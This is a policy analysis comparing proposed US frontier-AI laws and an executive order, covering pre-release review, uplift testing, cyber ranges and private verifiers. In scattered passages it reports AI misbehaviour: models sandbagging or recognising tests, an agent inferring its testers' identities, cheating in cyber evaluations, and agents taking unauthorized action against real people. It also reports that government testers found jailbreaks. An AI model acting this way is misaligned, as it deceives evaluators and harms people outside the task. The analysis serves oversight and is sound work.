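The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give officials much better information than S. 5616 would, but less power to act on it. As filed in the Senate, it would direct the Department of Energy to set up an evaluation program within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data, weights and details of how they trained it. They could not deploy a model without meeting these duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum, so a small company that missed a request for 30 days would owe at least $30 million.

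The department would offer classified tests and use red teams comparable in skill to sophisticated attackers. The tests would cover a wider range of dangers than S. 5616 does, including models that deceive their operators, escape human control or damage the labor market. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks. But the bill doesn't set a standard that models must meet, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving an alarming report.

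The sponsors wanted the program to produce evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements that the test results supported. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

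Chemical Facility Security News, in *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), argues that the duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, makes the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly turn into active regulation. A company that can't sell a product without cooperating is indeed regulated in any ordinary sense. But active regulation isn't certain to follow, because Congress would have to pass another statute before the department could refuse a model over its test results, and the program would expire if Congress did nothing.

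Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a quicker form of access in July 2026. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, as filed, would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including the weights and the software needed to run it. Like the June executive order, the bill defines frontier models by what they can do instead of by compute. The company would also have to enter the model in a public registry. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by King & Spalding, contrasts the bill's access requirement with the White House's voluntary scheme. The NSA would also give the company security guidance, but following it would be optional.

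The penalty clause is harder to follow. A company breaks the law by failing to provide access on time, but the fine is at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the "voluntary security guidance". If the NSA took two months to write the guidance, the wait could add $6 million to the fine. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. A company that had published its weights could not truly withdraw them, so it might be unable to use this grace period.

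In September, Warner introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would reportedly create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model before release, more than twice as long as in the July bill. Access alone would not let the board refuse a model. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Republican Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

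The Senate negotiators' draft that Reuters described in September went further. According to Stan, it combined the power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies. A duty of care is normally a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month.

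### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act would combine government access to models with a binding review. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced it on 18 September and introduced it with New York Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. (Mills gives the announcement date as the date of introduction.) The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the NSA would receive the models, along with information about their training, safety tests and planned release.

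The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. Officials could, for example, ask for a better filter on biology questions without blocking the model, a middle option that S. 5616 lacks. This bill also requires a review after substantial modifications, which S. 5616 doesn't mention.

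If the NSA used all 60 days and Alder then needed a month to carry out the recommendations, Alder could deploy after about 90 days, compared with 225 under S. 5616. This assumes that nobody disputes whether Alder has done what the NSA asked. Such disputes seem likely, because it is hard to verify that a developer has followed a recommendation like "make the model refuse dangerous requests." Developers would need a way to appeal at least as much as they would under S. 5616.

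Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about clearances, which matter when testing models for weapons knowledge that officials can't share. His argument about capacity is weaker, since the NSA would also need enough specialists to test every covered model within a month.

### The voluntary review in the June order

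President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides only for voluntary government access to models that meet its classified cyber benchmark. The order, as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, allows access for "up to 30 days" before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". It also rules out mandatory licensing, "preclearance" and "permitting".

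The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still be within the framework, even if the agencies needed longer. But Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the wait before public release can exceed 30 days, because the trusted partners typically get the model before the public does.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days for review and imposed no duty on the companies. Trump abandoned that draft in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, as BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), so the final figure of 30 days was a compromise that favored the companies. BGR found only one other notable change, the addition of the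 Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, likewise calls the signed text "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short for reviewers to find the risks. However, Fenwick notes that the federal government is a significant customer for many developers, and a company that refused a voluntary review might worry about its contracts.

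A developer might also worry about the government's other powers. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the Commerce Department issued a directive on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards). The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The two sides then negotiated in private for eighteen days.

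Warner was promoting his own legislation, so he had an interest in making the episode look bad. Even so, the episode weakens the argument that developers are better off without a review statute, because S. 5616 would have given Anthropic an explanation and a right of appeal. But the bill's procedure could have taken months, while Anthropic's dispute took eighteen days.

### When officials miss a deadline

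S. 5616 doesn't specify what happens if officials are still reviewing a model after 90 days. When a statute sets a deadline without a consequence for missing it, federal courts usually let the agency act late, so a prohibition on day 120 might be valid. The five-day deadline for notifying the developer is stricter, because the bill makes timely notice a condition of the prohibition. If officials finished a review on day 90 but didn't send the letter until day 96, the Under Secretary probably couldn't issue a prohibition. Together, the two deadlines would oddly reward an office for keeping a late review open.

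Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would have no deadline for its tests. A developer that had handed over everything would probably be free to deploy while it waited. But the bill doesn't define "participate", and the department could argue that a developer hasn't participated until the tests are over. If a court agreed, the bill would work like licensing with no time limit, even though nobody could formally refuse a model. Warner's July bill avoids this problem by letting a company release its model after 21 days, whether or not the NSA has looked at it.

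The American AI Security Act is the clearest about late reviews, since it permits deployment if the government doesn't finish its review in time. The NSA would therefore have to assign staff to reviews or lose its chance to object.

| Proposal | What it creates | Government's time | If officials don't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Notification, optional review, power to refuse | 90 days, plus 5 for the result | No express bar on deployment; late refusal possible |
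| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory access and testing | No limit | Probably free to deploy after cooperating |
| Secure AI Development Act | Mandatory access, registration | 21 days | Free to deploy |
| AI Safety Board bill | Mandatory access | 45 days, reportedly | Unconfirmed |
| American AI Security Act | Mandatory access, binding review | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Free to deploy |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access | Up to 30 days | Free to deploy |

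Letting developers release a model when the review deadline passes without a decision protects them from a slow or hostile agency. But if several companies submit models in the same month, reviewers might run out of time to examine a dangerous one. Making developers wait for a decision avoids that risk, but an understaffed office could then halt releases across the industry by failing to decide.

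The best compromise is probably a fixed standstill with release at the end, as in the American AI Security Act. The clock should start only once the developer has handed over everything required, so that it can't use up the time by responding slowly. Officials should have about a week to identify anything missing, so that they can't postpone the start indefinitely. If the law also included the explanations and appeals from S. 5616, a developer would know from the start when to expect an answer and what it could do about a refusal.

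## What tests before release can show

A law that lets officials refuse a model needs a standard for how much danger is too much, and tests that can show whether a model meets it. S. 5616 would have measured each model against "baseline risk", a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without a covered frontier model. The increase over that baseline is the model's uplift.

A marginal standard would instead compare the new model with what people can already do using other available models. The two standards lead to much the same result for the first model with a dangerous ability, but they can lead to opposite results for the second.

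### The second developer

Suppose 5 out of 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure using only search engines and textbooks. With a model that another company, Birch, released last year, 15 succeed. Alder Labs now wants to release a model with which 16 succeed. The law requires better safeguards if a model helps more than five extra people in 100. Alder's model fails the baseline test because 11 more people succeed with it than with search engines and textbooks alone, but it passes the marginal test because only one more succeeds than with Birch's model.

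Alder would object that blocking the release of its model protects nobody, since anyone denied it could use Birch's. That argument is good if Birch has published its weights, but much weaker if Birch only sells access, because Birch could still add a filter or ban dangerous customers, and Alder's release would make those measures useless.

A marginal standard also lets danger build up. If each new model helped four more novices than the last, five releases after Birch's would raise the number of successes from 15 to 35 without any model failing the test. One careless release, perhaps by a foreign company, would also allow every other developer to pass with an equally dangerous model. Regulators could prevent both problems by comparing new models with those available on a fixed date.

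They would also have to decide which models count as available. On expert-level hacking tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. If Mythos counted as available, GPT-5.5 added almost nothing on these tasks. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected users. If reviewers excluded it for that reason, they would compare GPT-5.5 with models such as GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model that scored 52.4%.

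A model that clearly fails the marginal test may soon pass it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that pace, a developer that officials refused in January might pass by summer with the same model. AISI doesn't claim, however, that open-weight models will keep up with the latest jumps in capability.

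The baseline is the better standard for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but the marginal comparison is useful for deciding whether a ban would help. S. 5616 arguably allows both, because a prohibition requires "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. However, its definition of the baseline doesn't specify whether the "person" is a novice or an expert. It also excludes only covered models, so a capable model below the compute threshold would raise the baseline.

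### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people but not others and compare what each group can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. The participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

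The main measure was whether participants could complete three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that doesn't cause disease. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models reducing the success rate by as much as 76% or increasing it by as much as 162%.

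Other results slightly favored the models. In the cell task, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Participants with models also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, again with a wide range (0.74 to 2.62). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

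The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give most novices a virologist's skills, but poor evidence that the models gave no dangerous help. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and developers have since released much stronger models. On the other hand, the participants received a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

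The group without models comes close to the baseline in S. 5616. Measuring what a new model adds to those already on the market would require a third group using existing models, and probably many more people, because the expected differences would be smaller. Even the simpler trial would take most of a 90-day review, so a review office would have to rely mainly on faster tests, such as sets of biology questions. Models already outperform experts on some of these, but the trial suggests that such scores can greatly exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab.

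### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber tests are quicker because the model can carry out the attack itself. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses that an attacker must exploit in sequence. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

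The range has no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The test also doesn't directly measure uplift as S. 5616 defines it, because it has no comparison group of people attacking the network without the model.

Mythos failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't prove Mythos was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the office network before reaching them. Soon afterwards, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Officials who had cleared the model because of its first result would have been wrong within weeks. This supports the rule in the American AI Security Act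 that developers must resubmit a model after substantial modifications.

The result of a cyber test also depends on how many tokens the model can use. AISI allowed 100 million per attempt, and Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit. A developer could honestly report a much lower score by stopping at 10 million. A successful attack proves that the model has the ability, but a failed one may only mean that the testers stopped too soon. Any regulation based on these tests should therefore require testers to allow a minimum number of tokens per attempt.

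In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the test called The Last Ones once in 10 attempts. It did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

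| Model | Weights | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

A marginal test should compare models in the form that an attacker can use. Kimi K3 would easily pass such a test against the best closed models, but the public versions of those models have safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the testers from using it for attacks. Kimi K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model.

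### Testing the safeguards

Testers often measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, then check separately whether the safeguards hold. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. The review under S. 5616 would need both kinds of result, because it would assess whether the developer has done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. A very capable model could therefore pass if its safeguards were good enough.

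AISI's testing of GPT-5.5 shows why officials should test the final version. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not verify the final configuration, so the public had to rely on the company's word.

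According to Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Mythos, skeptics note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests but caused no cyber catastrophe when it launched. The tests may exaggerate the danger, or the safeguards may have worked. An independent test of the released version would have helped to show which explanation is right. Testing safeguards is much less useful for open-weight models, because users can often remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

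### Tests that models recognize or outgrow

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it does in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability (sandbagging). In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. The experiment didn't measure how often models act differently when they work out who is testing them.

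AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging does the opposite, so officials can't assume that scores overstate the risk. They need to read records of what the model did as well as its score.

Tests also become too easy quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos then completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main test set on every attempt, so AISI couldn't measure the model's upper limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports that OpenAI's newer model scored 100% on two groups of tasks, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra failed to break into fully hardened targets, so harder tests can still find limits.

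S. 5616 would have given the Under Secretary a year to design the bill's evaluation, with no schedule for revising it. If AISI's doubling rate held, the tasks that models could complete would become almost six times longer during that year. A better bill would keep the standard fixed in regulation but let the office replace the test every few months.

### What government testers add

The case for government testing rests on independence and access to secrets. Some good public evidence supports the argument from independence. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model matched American ones released about two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, so the two estimates probably differed because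 of the choice of tests.

DeepSeek had a reason to make its model look strong, while a developer facing a possible ban would want its model to look harmless. Either developer could mislead officials with accurate results by choosing convenient tests. CAISI evaluated both DeepSeek's model and, earlier, Kimi K2 Thinking after their release, so neither evaluation directly shows what a review before release would catch.

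The jailbreak in GPT-5.5 is more relevant, because government testers found a weakness that the developer then had to fix. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. These findings are encouraging for government testing in general but less so for American testing, though CAISI may have found problems that nobody disclosed.

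The argument that government testers are useful because they have access to classified information is plausible but harder to check. A company can't test for weapons knowledge that it isn't allowed to see, and CAISI's agreements let experts from several agencies test models in classified settings. But none of the published evaluations described here reports a finding that depended on classified information.

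Tests can be useful to officials without being classified, as long as models haven't seen the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, which the government has since renamed CAISSI. Scale argues that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely circulated ones. The company sells this kind of work, but the argument is sound.

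Under S. 5616, government reviewers might mostly reread the developer's results, although a government-designed test would at least prevent developers from choosing the most favorable one. This concern applies much less to the American AI Security Act, which MeriTalk reports would give the NSA access to the model itself.

A testing center that is independent of developers can still face political pressure. White House officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The joint report on Kimi K3 still appeared in July. By November, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). There is no evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders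 can't check findings that the center doesn't publish.

Hands-on testing also has risks. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. A review office would need secure facilities before it ran similar tests. Once the office has them, Congress should require it to test the final version of any model whose developer reports results near the danger level, and to spot-check some models whose developers report nothing worrying.

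## Private auditors and the power to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, developers would publish information about their models, private firms would check the largest developers, and the government would intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. There would be no routine government review before release, so a developer could release a model as soon as it had published the required report. This would avoid the delays that S. 5616 could cause, but officials might never examine the model.

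The text filed in the U.S. House defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a CBRN or cyber weapon in a way that isn't publicly available, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

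The definition excludes information that people can find in similar form from sources other than foundation models. Alder Labs therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that Birch's model gives the same one. This rule is close to the baseline standard in S. 5616. Alder might still argue that help from a free open-weight model counts as "publicly available" assistance, and the sponsors should settle this in the text.

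### The duties in each tier

Every frontier developer, even one with no revenue, would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would include routine details such as the release date and supported languages, along with the model's intended uses and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details as long as they gave an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the new official who would run the program.

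However, the report only has to include the risk assessments that a developer conducts under its risk framework, and developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework. A small developer that had never tested its model for dangerous abilities could presumably leave that part blank.

Large frontier developers would need to write, publish and follow such a framework. It would have to explain how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects unreleased weights. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements, and the frameworks would be due within a year. A developer could change its framework at any time, provided it published a justification within 30 days of any significant change. A company under commercial pressure could therefore weaken a safeguard and release a model up to 30 days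 before publishing its justification, as long as the framework still met the minimum requirements.

These developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following their frameworks, and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. They would have to register with the Under Secretary, name their main owners and pay a fee. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls this the first federal registry of frontier developers. The bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a registration, so registration is not a license. The penalty for operating a frontier model without registering would be $10,000 a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for breaking the other transparency rules.

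Very large frontier developers would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor that the Under Secretary licenses. The IVO would have access to the company's records, staff and systems, and would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to assess whether that response was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to file an extra report within seven days.

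A developer wouldn't need the IVO's approval, or even a new report, before releasing a model. It could release one in January even if the IVO's next full report might not arrive until June.

### Following a plan and having a good one

An annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while an IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. Suppose Alder promises in its framework to test each new model with 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens and to strengthen its safeguards if the model answers more than 45 correctly. If Alder did this every time, the auditor would report full compliance. An IVO could object that the test doesn't show whether the safeguards work against a determined user.

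Compliance audits are still useful, because even an excellent framework doesn't protect people if staff ignore it. Auditors can also do them now, since checking whether a company follows its own framework doesn't require a settled science of AI risk. But a developer with $4 billion in revenue and $20 billion in AI spending over 36 months would face only the compliance audit, because its revenue is too low for the top tier. For that developer, the federal minimum requirements would be the only check on a weak framework.

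### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

IVOs would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill tells them to consider how likely and how large both are, which amounts to comparing expected values:

expected harm = probability of a catastrophe × harm if it happens

Suppose Alder's model would bring $20 billion in benefits a year and might contribute to an attack that kills 50,000 people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the attack would do $500 billion in harm. At a 1% annual chance of an attack, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, so the model passes easily. It would pass at any chance below 4%, but few people would accept a risk close to that for a better office assistant. If the benefits doubled, the limit would rise to 8%.

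The standard also doesn't require cheap improvements. A $10 million filter that halved the 1% risk would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm every year, but Alder's model passes without it. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it would probably prevent, a rule that resembles the usual test for negligence.

Considering benefits is reasonable. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help defenders repair them, and a rule that counted only the danger might keep the model from those defenders. But nobody has good data on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. One competent IVO might estimate it at 0.1% and another at 10%, and Alder would pass easily with the first and fail badly with the second. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments. These should include a common method for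 estimating probabilities and an upper limit on risk that no amount of benefit can offset.

### How an emergency order works

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, including one too small to need an IVO. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to respond to a referral, so a Secretary friendly with the company could ignore it.

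The first step is a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary found there was no time. The order can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, for example by limiting access to vetted customers. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.

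The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it, but the bill doesn't define that term. The bill lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer, so the hearing is better suited to exposing weak evidence than to providing an independent judgment.

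A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the Secretary's main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding. The Secretary must issue the final order while the provisional one is still in force and after deciding any hearing the developer requested. If the Secretary takes too long over the hearing, the provisional order expires and can no longer be made final. This is much better for developers than S. 5616, under which officials could gain from missing a deadline.

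A developer can't go to court before there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds. Once there is a final order, it can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and suing doesn't suspend the order. If a provisional order lapses and no final order follows, the developer may never get an ordinary court to review the provisional order, even if it lost up to 45 days of business.

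Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, more than twice the daily revenue of a company that only just qualified for the top tier. That makes it a far stronger deterrent than the $1 million a day in S. 5616. Anyone who willfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

An order would automatically cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so Alder couldn't avoid it by distilling the model into a smaller one. But it probably wouldn't bind outsiders who had already downloaded the weights, because the bill applies to them only if they know of the order and act together with the developer.

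### A suspension from referral to rescission

Suppose Alder's IVO finds a jailbreak that lets users of a released model build software that can disable a regional power grid. Alder disputes the danger, and both sides use nearly all the time the bill allows before Alder produces a better safeguard.

| Date | Event | Days since the IVO's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk | 0 |
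| 4 March | The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary | 3 |
| 6 March | The Secretary gives Alder two days to fix the problem | 5 |
| 8 March | Alder receives a provisional order suspending the model | 7 |
| 18 March | Last day for Alder to request a hearing, which it does | 17 |
| 17 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide; Alder loses | 47 |
| 20 April | The Secretary issues a final order | 50 |
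| 25 April | Alder sues | 55 |
| 1 June | Alder finishes its new safeguard and applies for rescission | 92 |
| 15 June | Last day for the Secretary to decide; the Secretary rescinds the order | 106 |

The two-day notice on 6 March is invented, since the bill sets no minimum notice period. Alder's model is unavailable for 99 days, and 43 of those pass before the company can bring an ordinary lawsuit. If Alder had kept selling the model throughout, the fines could have reached $990 million.

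Alder should have asked for a hearing immediately. A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the Secretary's decision if that is sooner, so an early request would have forced the Secretary to issue a final order sooner and let Alder reach a judge sooner. If Alder had never fixed the problem, the final order would have lapsed on 19 July unless the Secretary made a new finding.

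The bill requires the Secretary to rescind an order once the developer meets the conditions written in it or the risk is gone. This protects developers from an official who keeps adding demands. The Secretary must also send each order to four congressional committees within three days.

The FRONTIER Act would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors may have wanted to prevent a repeat of the June directive against Anthropic. But the rule applies only when such a risk is a substantial part of the government's reason, so an administration could avoid it by citing another national security concern.

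### Auditors that developers choose and pay

A very large developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. The tier has only about five companies, so an IVO that lost one client would lose about a fifth of its possible market. The bill sets no minimum term for these contracts, so a developer could replace its IVO after a harsh report.

The bill includes some safeguards. Applicants for a license must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, perhaps too strong, because they could easily protect their licenses by listing every conceivable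 weakness.

The bill bans tying annual compliance auditors' pay to the audit results, and it bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Congress should write those rules into the statute too, because IVOs have the more important job and a future Under Secretary could weaken a regulation.

The bill would also make IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity is practical because few firms could insure themselves against billions of dollars in damages, but it means a careless IVO could lose almost nothing except its license. The bill also bans IVOs from knowingly misleading officials but sets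 no fine for doing so.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and whether they were still independent. It could recommend changes but not discipline anyone. Its first report, due 12 months after enactment, would come too early to judge how IVOs behave. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, and developers would have a year from the first license to retain an IVO. If that license came 90 days after the rules, the developers' deadline would be about 21 months after enactment, and the first full assessment could arrive six months later.

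Even that schedule could be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, warns that evaluation methods and a body of certified assessors don't yet exist and will take years to build. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this, because the duty to retain an IVO begins only after the Under Secretary licenses one with capacity to take on work. But if no good applicant appears, very large developers could go without an IVO indefinitely.

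Auditors also need good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but it has no express rule that developers must record safety decisions as they make them. An IVO that arrived in June might have to reconstruct the decisions behind a January release from emails and memories. The Under Secretary could require developers to keep a record of these decisions as part of the minimum framework, with little added burden.

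### Fathom's case for competing verifiers

The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard and letting licensed verifiers compete to develop better tests, instead of fixing one method in law. This is a good argument against writing tests into law, because AISI's experience with Mythos shows how quickly a test can become too easy.

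The argument that competition would make verifiers strict is less convincing, because the developer is the customer and may prefer a fast, friendly verifier to a thorough one. Fathom answers that verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes, but the immunity in the bill removes much of that accountability. Catastrophes are also so rare that a poor IVO could go many years without an obvious failure.

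Officials would therefore need to check the IVOs' work. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If the Under Secretary regularly gave this work to a second IVO that the developer hadn't chosen, developers would have less to gain from hiring a lenient IVO.

### Acting before a catastrophe is imminent

Suppose an IVO finds that Alder's safeguards are inadequate but that no catastrophe is imminent. Alder must reply within 14 days, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Alder could reply that it disagrees and keep selling the model. The Under Secretary could order another assessment and might be able to require some corrections through regulation, but has no clear power to order Alder to fix the problem.

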